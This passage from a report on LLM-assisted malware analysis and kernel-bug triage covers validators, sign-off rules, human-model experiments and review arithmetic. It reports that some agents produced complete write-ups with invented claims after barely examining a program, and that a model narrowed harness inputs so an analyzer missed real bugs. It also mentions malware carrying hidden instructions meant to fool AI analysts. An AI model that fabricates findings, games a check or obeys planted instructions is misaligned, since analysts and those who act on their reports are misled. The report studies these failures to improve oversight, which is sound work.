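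In the EVIDENT system, the model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up everything the suspect code needs. The analysis tool Frama-C/Eva then computes which values are possible and checks whether the error can occur. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if Eva rules out the error and the harness passes a set of checks. In one experiment, the researchers gave the same harnesses and Eva results to GPT-5.5, with access to the kernel source, and let it make the final decision. They also tested two systems that leave the decision to a model, BugLens and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5.

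| Who decides | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Eva, in EVIDENT | 102 (64%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, given EVIDENT's harnesses and results | 98 (61%) | 4 (10%) |
| BugLens | 127 (79%) | 14 (35%) |
| Codex | 124 (78%) | 18 (45%) |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 (77%) | 11 (28%) |

GPT-5.5 had all the evidence Eva produced and still did worse. It dismissed a real bug in four cases. In three of them, it made a mistake about how C handles integers, and in the fourth, it overruled an alarm from Eva because it judged the operation safe. A stricter prompt helped Codex but did not solve the problem.

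BugLens had higher overall accuracy than EVIDENT (76.5% against 71.0%) because most of the warnings were false alarms and BugLens dismissed more of them. The overall accuracy figure does not show the 14 bugs it lost.

A model can still influence a program's decision if it chooses what the program examines. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.5 choose the input values in the harness and removed the checks, Eva wrongly ruled out nine real bugs, eight of them because the model had restricted an input too narrowly. EVIDENT prevents this by letting each such input take any value its type allows. It lost none of 40 bugs, but that result is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%.

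The method needs source code and an exactly defined error, such as writing past the end of an array. A claim that a program steals passwords has no such definition. A malware pipeline can still divide the work similarly where a fixed test exists. For example, GPT-5's XLoader script had to reproduce bytes captured from memory.

### Errors that the model and its validator share

One of the kernel bugs shows how the same mistake can reappear at every stage. The driver copies values into a 16-item array after checking that the requested count is at most 16. The count is a signed 64-bit number, so a negative value passes the check. The driver then stores the count as a 32-bit number, which turns −(2³² − 17) into 17, and the loop writes past the end of the array.

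The code looks safe because the check sits next to the loop, so a model that judges the warning can dismiss it on the basis of the check. A model that writes the harness can limit the input to values from 0 to 16. This leaves the bug out of the program that Eva analyzes, so Eva correctly finds no error. An earlier LLM-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed this warning.

Several models can share weaknesses that a different prompt won't fix. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues at Ricerca Security ran three agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles and found four weaknesses behind their failures: bias from training, too much trust in tool output, limited memory for context, and persistence with a failing plan. A validator that has similar training and reads the same tool output would probably share at least the first two.

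How often validators fail on the same claims matters more than how many there are. Suppose each validator catches 80% of the errors it can detect in the earlier report, where 10 of the 50 claims are false.

| | False claims left after one validator | After two validators |
|---|---|---|
| Each validator can see all ten errors, and they miss errors independently | 2 | 0.4 |
| Four errors look true to every model | 5.2 | 4.2 |

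In the second case, the extra validator removes only one more false claim. If each validator also rejects 10% of the true claims, adding the second raises the number of true claims lost from four to nearly eight of the 40. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody seems to have measured the overlap for malware.

fast16 suggests that the overlap can be large, since models from five companies settled on the same rootkit explanation. A validator is more likely to catch such an error if it works from new evidence, such as the raw bytes, another decompiler or a run of the program.

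### Repeated runs

Running the same analysis several times can show which claims are unstable. Qian and colleagues compared the labels from each pair of runs using the Jaccard distance. For label sets *A* and *B*, this is

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two runs report five labels each and share four, they report six different labels in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 4/6, or 33%. Malaika's average distance was 39%, so two runs on the same app shared about 61% of their combined labels on average. For Codex with GPT-5.4, the average distance was 80%.

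The label sets often varied less between runs when the researchers counted only the true labels. For Claude Code, the distance between runs fell from 42% for all labels to 27% for the true ones. This suggests that false labels vary more between runs, so a label that appears in only one run of three is worth rechecking. For Malaika, the distance fell only from 39% to 35%, and for the version without ATT&CK search it barely changed. The researchers didn't test whether dropping unstable labels would improve a report.

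A system can also look very consistent by always leaving out the same behaviours. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest semantic entropy of any system tested, so its summaries had almost the same meaning each time, but it found fewer true labels than Malaika.

Repeated runs do not remove errors that a model makes every time. Li and colleagues ran every method three times on each kernel warning and used the majority result. Codex still dismissed 18 of the 40 real bugs, so it must have made the same mistake in most of its runs on each one. Three runs also cost three times as much, which for Malaika would be about $1 per app, compared with $0.33 for a single run that includes the Reviewer.

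### Watching the model's own uncertainty

A signal that takes less computation may already exist inside a single run. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token. If one token has nearly all the probability, the model is confident, and if several have similar probabilities, it may be guessing. The entropy of the distribution, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures this uncertainty. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 97% to 3% gives about 0.2 bits.

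Lin, Chao and Chen, of the security company CyCraft, presented a system based on this idea at the Black Hat USA 2025 conference. Their abstract, *Pay Attention to the Clue* (2025), describes the problem that a model's early guesses become evidence for later ones. Their system extracts clues from the decompiled code, such as Windows function names and characteristic constants, then uses entropy and "attention tracking" to check that the model bases its answers on these clues.

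Attention determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. When a model writes that a function uses a certain cipher, the answer has some basis in the code if the model gave weight to the constant that identifies the cipher. If it gave most weight to a function name it had invented a few steps earlier, it may only be repeating a guess. A system could then stop the model and ask for more evidence before the guess affects its analysis of other functions.

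Conference Intel's *Clue-Driven Reverse Engineering by LLM in Real-World Malware Analysis* (2025), a third-party summary of the talk, calls the system Celebi. According to the summary, CyCraft tested it on malware from the hacking group APT41 with more than 800 functions whose names had been removed. Celebi reportedly performed better for the number of tokens it used than an approach that works upwards from the smallest functions, and it resisted instructions hidden in the malware to fool AI analysts. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives a catch rate or a false rejection rate.

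Entropy is also a noisy measure of whether a claim is true. It rises when a model has several good ways to phrase the same fact, such as "writes" and "creates", so a check should look at the tokens that carry the claim, such as an algorithm's name or an address. Entropy can be low for a false claim. A model that reads a wrong server path in radare2's output will copy it with high confidence because the path is in its input, and attention tracking will show that the model used it.

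Attention weights are normally available only to whoever runs the model, so this part of the method suits open-weight models better than models behind a commercial API. Some commercial APIs return token probabilities, which an analyst could use to decide which claims to read first.

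## Analyst review and sign-off

Token probabilities can help an analyst decide which claims to read first, but a person still has to accept or reject each one. Sign-off is when a named analyst accepts a claim or verdict for use, for example in a blocklist or a published report. The name matters because a model can't be held responsible for a mistake. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager, the chief or the vendor would be responsible if a model got something wrong.

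### Rules in use and rules on paper

The interviews covered 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Thurner and colleagues marked each statement as either something people already did or something they only expected to do, and they put checking model output by hand in the first group. One engineer said that experienced colleagues review and cross-check the output, and a security chief described a company policy that forbids the use of uncontrolled AI output. These accounts are self-reported, and Thurner and colleagues warn that some people may have overstated how thoroughly they check.

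Another interviewee's team requires at least two people to approve a playbook (written instructions for handling an incident) before releasing it. Requiring the same approval for model output was still an idea, as was using a second model to check the first.

Some companies have published their rules for reviewing AI output. The security company Intrinsec writes that AI speeds up its threat intelligence work but that the analyst makes the final decision. In one of its cases, the model concluded that a server was blocking certain IP addresses, but the analyst caught the error. The server was actually filtering by User-Agent, the text a browser or other program sends to identify itself. After a piece of research appeared that could not be reproduced, G DATA (2026) concluded that researchers must verify any model output before they publish it. The company couldn't tell whether a model had written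 the research.

Other rules are proposals. Security Arsenal, a security company, recommends treating model output like the unreviewed work of a junior analyst and requiring sign-off before anyone acts on a recommendation, such as blocking a file's hash. anpa1200's *AI CTI Control Matrix*, a set of templates for threat intelligence teams, calls for a log entry before AI-assisted output enters a finished product or a detection rule. In *AI Malware Analysis Needs Evidence Packets*, a post on his personal blog, Crosley (2026) leaves the verdict and decisions about disclosure and repair to the analyst.

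| Source | Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team interviewed by Thurner and colleagues | Experienced colleagues cross-check by hand | Any model output | In use, by its own account |
| Another team interviewed by Thurner and colleagues | Two people approve before release | Playbooks | Existing principle, only envisaged for model output |
| Intrinsec | The analyst makes the final decision | Threat intelligence work | In use, by its own account |
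| G DATA | Verify before publishing | Published research | Stated requirement |
| Security Arsenal | An analyst approves before anyone acts | Blocks and similar actions | Proposed |
| anpa1200 | Log the review before use | Finished products and detection rules | Proposed |
| Crosley | The analyst decides | Verdict, disclosure, repair | Proposed |

Few of these rules specify whether the signature covers each claim or only the verdict. Project Ire's report on the program that disables antivirus software had a sound verdict but also contained the unsupported claim about debuggers. An analyst would have been right to sign off on the verdict but not on every claim. If a report has a single signature at the bottom, a reader who copies one claim from it can't tell whether anyone checked that claim.

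Security Arsenal also proposes requiring the model's verdicts to agree with outside sources such as VirusTotal in at least 90% of sampled cases before its output can influence a case's priority. This is a poor test for files that scanners have missed, because a model that correctly contradicts the scanners scores lower.

Sample size also matters. A model that agrees with the sources 80% of the time overall would still reach 90% agreement in about one in five samples of 20 cases, but in less than 1% of samples of 100.

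### One claim, four uses

Suppose that a model reports that a program contacts a certain domain. The evidence an analyst should demand depends on what happens next.

If a claim in an internal note is false, a colleague loses some time. The note doesn't need a signature, as long as it carries a label such as Sidekick's "draft" that stays attached when somebody copies the note.

When a domain is published as an indicator, strangers will block it or search their logs for it, and a correction may never reach them. The analyst first has to confirm that the domain is in the file and what it is for. SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* points out that a domain's purpose often depends on context, since a report may mention a domain because attackers registered it or only to describe normal network traffic. XLoader's decoy domains are a harder case, because the malware does contact them.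 Crosley adds that a live indicator may identify a victim, so someone has to decide when to publish as well as what to publish.

An automatic block takes effect immediately, and the damage depends on what the rule blocks and how easily someone can undo it. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study considered delay the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A manager in the study disagreed, giving the example of a model that blocks a business partner's domain or cuts off a critical server. Blocking a domain can cut off everything hosted there, while blocking a hash stops only one exact file, which usually limits the damage unless many machines need that file.

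A workable compromise is to approve narrow, easily reversed blocks in advance, so that the system can act first and an analyst can review them soon afterwards. An analyst should still sign off beforehand on any block that could stop a business from operating. One company in the interviews, with more than 150,000 employees, already uses a model to triage alerts about a single account logging in from two distant places in an impossibly short time. Microsoft's "conviction cases" for Project Ire come closer to automatic blocking, although Microsoft describes use inside Defender as a future step.

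When a claim supports **attribution** to a particular group or country, the file alone is weak evidence because its author can plant a name in it. Under Zeltser's guidelines for writing malware reports, a report identifies the malware family but does not attribute it to a threat actor.

Models can also state an attribution more firmly than the source does. In an example from anpa1200, a vendor writes that two groups are "possibly linked" and the model's summary calls them "linked". A model may also merge two groups that no primary source has confirmed to be the same. The analyst should therefore compare the wording with the original source, not just check that the source exists.

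### What the analyst has to see before signing

A reviewer who gets only a finished report can judge whether its claims sound plausible, but false claims can sound plausible too. Crosley proposes giving the reviewer an evidence packet instead, with every conclusion next to the artifact that supports it. His example is Zane St. John's investigation of a cheap Android projector. St. John noticed that the device was looking up suspicious domains before he had used it, then had Claude Code inspect its preinstalled apps. The network record didn't come from the model, so if one of those domains also appeared in an app's code, the two pieces of evidence would support each other.

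Crosley's template is a proposal, and he gives no measurements of whether it helps reviewers. Combined with the records that earlier checks produce, a usable packet would contain:

- each claim with its evidence record, including the hash of the file or unpacked layer
- the checks that the claim has passed, and any objection from a validator
- a result that would prove the claim wrong
- the work nobody did, such as components still packed or code paths not followed
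- a log of what the model opened and ran
- the proposed use, such as an internal note or an automatic block

For the claim that the function at 0x401230 writes a Run key, the packet would show the call, the registry path and the matching sandbox event. A run in which the function finishes without changing the registry would disprove the claim. The unfinished work might be testing the program without administrator rights.

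The list of unfinished work is easy to leave out, but it is the only part of the packet that helps with omissions.

### Forty-eight reverse engineers with a model beside them

The most detailed experiment on people and models working together on binaries is *Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They recorded about 109 hours of work by 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person analysed two programs in IDA Pro and had a model's help on one of them, chosen at random.

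Neither program was malware. RPC was a server with its own communication protocol, and Secrets was an encrypted file manager. Each had only 26 functions and no obfuscation. Participants could read the code but not run it, and had to explain how an outsider could read a protected file. The study ran in 2024 and 2025, and participants chose among five models, with GPT-4o as the default. The models could summarise or rename functions, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions in a chat.

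Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8 for the facts it got right. The understanding rate was this score divided by the minutes spent. With a model, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and was not significantly different from the experts' rate. The experts' rate did not change significantly. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.06 for what appears to be the same group working without a model.

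On four functions that implement well-known algorithms, experts using a model were at least 248% faster on average, but they were at least 314% slower on two custom functions.

#### The false statements in the write-ups

Each person analyzed one program with a model and one without, producing 96 write-ups. In each condition, 10 of the 48 write-ups (about 21%) contained at least one misunderstanding. Since analysts also make mistakes when working unaided, a fair test of a reviewed model report would compare its errors with theirs.

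Three write-ups described vulnerabilities that didn't exist, all by participants who had a model. When asked to look for vulnerabilities, the model had suggested a buffer overflow in three different functions of the RPC program, and the participants repeated the claim in their write-ups. They spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions.

With only three cases, all three would occur among people using a model about 12% of the time even if the model made no difference. But the recordings show that the model suggested each overflow, so chance is a poor explanation. About 24 of the RPC write-ups came from people with a model, so the rate for that program is roughly one in eight.

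These participants were analysing the program themselves and consulting the model as they went, so the experiment doesn't measure how often someone reviewing a finished report would catch an error. It does show that a person can have the code open, spend a long time on the right function and still accept a false claim. They may have spent the extra time pursuing the overflow instead of testing whether it existed. A debugger would have been the natural way to test it, but the rules didn't allow one.

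EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, says in its online summary that participants pursued false leads from the model in about 20% of sessions. The paper doesn't support that figure, because half of the 20 write-ups with misunderstandings came from people working without a model.

Understanding also varied with how people used the model. Nine of the ten participants with the highest understanding rates asked all their questions about most functions on the first visit. The top ten averaged 1.7 questions per function, against 3.4 for the bottom ten, and used the model less on long functions. Names and comments that participants wrote themselves were associated with better understanding, but those the model added were not. These are correlations, and better analysts may need fewer questions. They still give some reason to have reviewers write their own one-line description of a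 function before approving the model's.

### When the agent writes the whole analysis

The models in that experiment are now old, and several of the same researchers have since tested newer ones on the same two programs. In *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), nine models worked alone, five times on each program, and the researchers scored the write-ups on seven of the original points. They compared the models with the ten people who had the highest understanding rates on each program.

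| | RPC score | Secrets score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 | 75 and 47 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | About 11 minutes for each program, averaged over the three models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | As above |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | As above |

Statistically, these three models were at most one point worse than the best people on both programs. The other six were not consistently that good, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.2 and 3.2. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models' training ended, so the models may have seen them. The scoring also gives points for correct facts but subtracts none for false ones, so a score of 6.8 is a poor guide to how many false claims a reviewer would have to find.

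Seventeen runs scored zero. In 71% of them, the model made at most two meaningful requests to the disassembler but still produced a complete write-up with invented claims. All of these runs came from open-weight models. A reviewer who sees the log can notice within seconds that the model barely examined the program, instead of having to discover this by checking the write-up claim by claim.

The best agents in the study never renamed functions or added comments, although they had the tools to do so and the people did both as they worked. A reviewer who opens the program after such a run finds no names or comments to explain the report's conclusions and has to work out again what the code does. Asking the agent to save its names and comments in the disassembler's database, labeled as written by a model, would help.

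### Why reviewers stop checking

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output without enough checking. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, it received the highest rating of the five risks discussed, ahead of hallucination. A few interviewees admitted they don't always verify a model's output. One manager expected the habit to grow gradually. People find that the tool works, so "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?", and then they skip it again.

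The people interviewed named several causes, including inexperience, time pressure, fatigue, and models' coherent explanations of wrong answers. They also suspected that analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. One expert in the experiment by Basque and colleagues reported working faster and less carefully with the model and sometimes missing important details.

People using other kinds of automation, in aviation, medicine and the military, also skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about, according to a review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees favoured letting models raise too many alarms and leaving the final check to people, but more alarms give people more to check, which makes them check less carefully.

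*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models rely on security tools, summarises research on two kinds of error people make. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss something the tool didn't flag. A reviewer who signed off on the false overflow would make an error of commission, while one who signed off on a fast16 report that never mentions the Lua framework would make an error of omission.

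According to the same paper, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A constant at a cited address is easy to check in this sense, because the analyst can look it up much faster than find it. Checking the claim that fast16's purpose is sabotage takes much of the work of the original analysis, so a longer explanation from the model may only make the claim more persuasive.

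The other remedy is to have analysts decide before they see the model's answer. An analyst could read the main functions and write down a provisional verdict first. This takes time, so it makes most sense for verdicts and for blocks that are hard to undo.

Citations can also mislead a reader who doesn't open them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) cite work showing that people trust model output more when it contains references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. The effect wears off once people look the references up and find them wrong. They also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on model output without checking its accuracy. In their own survey of 192 people, 11% said they consciously trust a model less when more is at stake. None of this research concerns malware analysts, who ought to be more suspicious than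 the average user.

### How many false claims survive a review

In an illustrative report, four of the 40 claims are false. A reviewer reads every claim, rejects half of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. This leaves two false claims and an average of 34.2 true ones. The review lowers the false share from 10% to about 5.5% (2/36.2), but it also removes an average of 1.8 true claims.

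In general, let *e* be the share of claims that are false before the review, *c* the catch rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The false claims that remain make up *e*(1 − *c*) of the original report, and the true ones (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*). The share of the remaining claims that are false is therefore

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

The table gives the result for several starting points, with a false rejection rate of 5% throughout.

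| False before review | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% |

The share of false claims in a report before review matters as much as the reviewer's catch rate. An unreviewed report with 5% false claims would be slightly more accurate than one that started with 10% and had half of them caught by a reviewer. This is a good reason to run automatic checks first. But those checks remove the easiest errors, and the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the rest. A team therefore can't assume that a catch rate measured on raw model output will hold after the automatic checks.

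Published catch rates for this kind of review are hard to find, but a team can estimate its own by planting false claims in reports. If reviewers find five of ten planted claims, the estimate is 50%, although with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The team should model the planted claims on errors its own systems have made, so that they aren't unusually easy to find, and must remove them before releasing the reports.

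### Choosing which claims to check

Many reviewers won't have time for all 40 claims. A reviewer who checks ten at random will miss all four false claims if those four are among the 30 left unchecked. The probability of this is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37, or about 30%.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every false claim they read. If they recognise only half, the chance that they catch none rises to about 58%. Even a perfect reviewer would have to read 21 of the 40 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.

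A reviewer who finds one false claim may still leave others in the report. In a report with 40 claims, 4 of them false, a reviewer who checks 10 claims and catches half of the errors among them removes 0.5 false claims on average. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims they check, the false share drops only from 10% to about 9%. If nobody rechecks the other 30 claims, the sign-off is weak evidence that the report is accurate.

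Random checks treat an internal note and an automatic block alike, although the damage from an error is very different. Let *H* be the hours of damage if a false claim gets through, *t* the hours a check takes, and *L* the hours of damage from rejecting a true claim, for example because malware stays unblocked. Checking the claim is worthwhile on average when

*e* × *c* × *H* > *t* + (1 − *e*) × *r* × *L*

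With *e* at 10% and *c* at 50%, a false note that wastes one hour justifies at most three minutes of checking, and less if the reviewer also rejects some true notes. A false block that causes 40 hours of disruption justifies up to two hours. If wrongly rejecting a block would lose 20 hours and the reviewer rejects 5% of true ones, the expected loss from those rejections is 0.9 hours, so a 15-minute check is still worthwhile. If the false rejection rate is above about 10%, the review would do more harm than good.

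Suppose that four of the 40 claims lead to blocks, six are published indicators and 30 are internal notes, and that a false claim of each type would waste 40 hours, 10 hours and 1 hour respectively.

| How the reviewer picks ten claims | Share of the possible damage they cover |
|---|---|
| At random | 25% on average |
| By consequence (the four blocks and six indicators) | 88% |

The hours are invented, but the result holds whenever errors in a few claims could cause most of the damage. It becomes stronger if those claims are also more often false. That is plausible, since they often concern behaviour, and claims about behaviour were the least reliable kind in Karbab's audit.

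A claim's consequence also includes its effect on every conclusion that depends on it. If a verdict relies on a note that a function decrypts the next stage, an error in that note can lead to a wrong block, even though the note looks harmless on its own. The claim map in the evidence packet should therefore also link each conclusion to the claims it depends on.

Random checks have the advantage of giving a rough estimate of how many claims in the whole report are false. If one of ten randomly chosen claims is false, there could be anywhere from one to about 16 false claims among the 40. Still, a reviewer who finds three or four false claims in the sample should stop and return the report. A sensible approach is to check every claim that leads to a block, a publication or an attribution, plus a few random ones from the rest.

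### When the model saves time

EURECOM says the work experts do to check and correct a model's output can cancel out the time the model saves. It compares its results with a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, in which experienced software developers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Whether the same happens in malware analysis depends on a few quantities that a team can measure.

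Let *T* be the minutes the analysis would take without a model, *M* the minutes an analyst spends prompting and steering it, *n* the number of claims, and *v* the minutes needed to check one. Each rejected claim takes another *d* minutes to correct or investigate. The reviewer rejects *ec* + (1 − *e*)*r* of the claims, so the model saves time when

*M* + *nv* + *n*[*ec* + (1 − *e*)*r*]*d* < *T*

For the 40-claim report, suppose the analysis would take four hours by hand, steering the model takes 30 minutes, and each rejected claim takes 15 minutes to sort out. The reviewer rejects 3.8 claims on average, which adds 57 minutes. To stay within four hours, the reviewer has 153 minutes for checking, or about 3.8 minutes per claim. Using the model saves about half an hour if each check takes three minutes, but takes about 47 minutes longer than working by hand if each check takes five.

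If an analyst checks only the ten most consequential claims, at five minutes each, the total time falls to about 94 minutes, a saving of almost two and a half hours. On average, though, 3.5 of the four false claims stay in the report. The time is saved only if the unchecked claims stay labelled as unverified and nobody acts on them. Otherwise, someone may block the wrong domain and have to spend time fixing the mistake later.

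G DATA's decryption script does well by this formula because running it settled several claims at once, so checking time no longer grew with the number of claims.

The formula's result also depends on whose time it counts. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. In the NDSS experiment, novices gained the most speed. A team that gives novices a model may therefore produce more reports without having more people qualified to sign them. If a novice spends an hour producing a report and an expert spends two hours reviewing it, the expert saves time only if doing the analysis alone would have taken more than two hours.

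Faster agents don't remove this limit. In tests by Doria and colleagues, the three best agents finished the RPC program about 64 minutes sooner than the best people, and the Secrets program about 35 minutes sooner. If each write-up contained 40 claims, checking them all would cancel this lead at 1.6 minutes per claim on RPC and 0.9 minutes on Secrets. The real margin would be a little wider because nobody has to watch an agent work, but it would still be narrow for claims about behaviour, which take longer to check.
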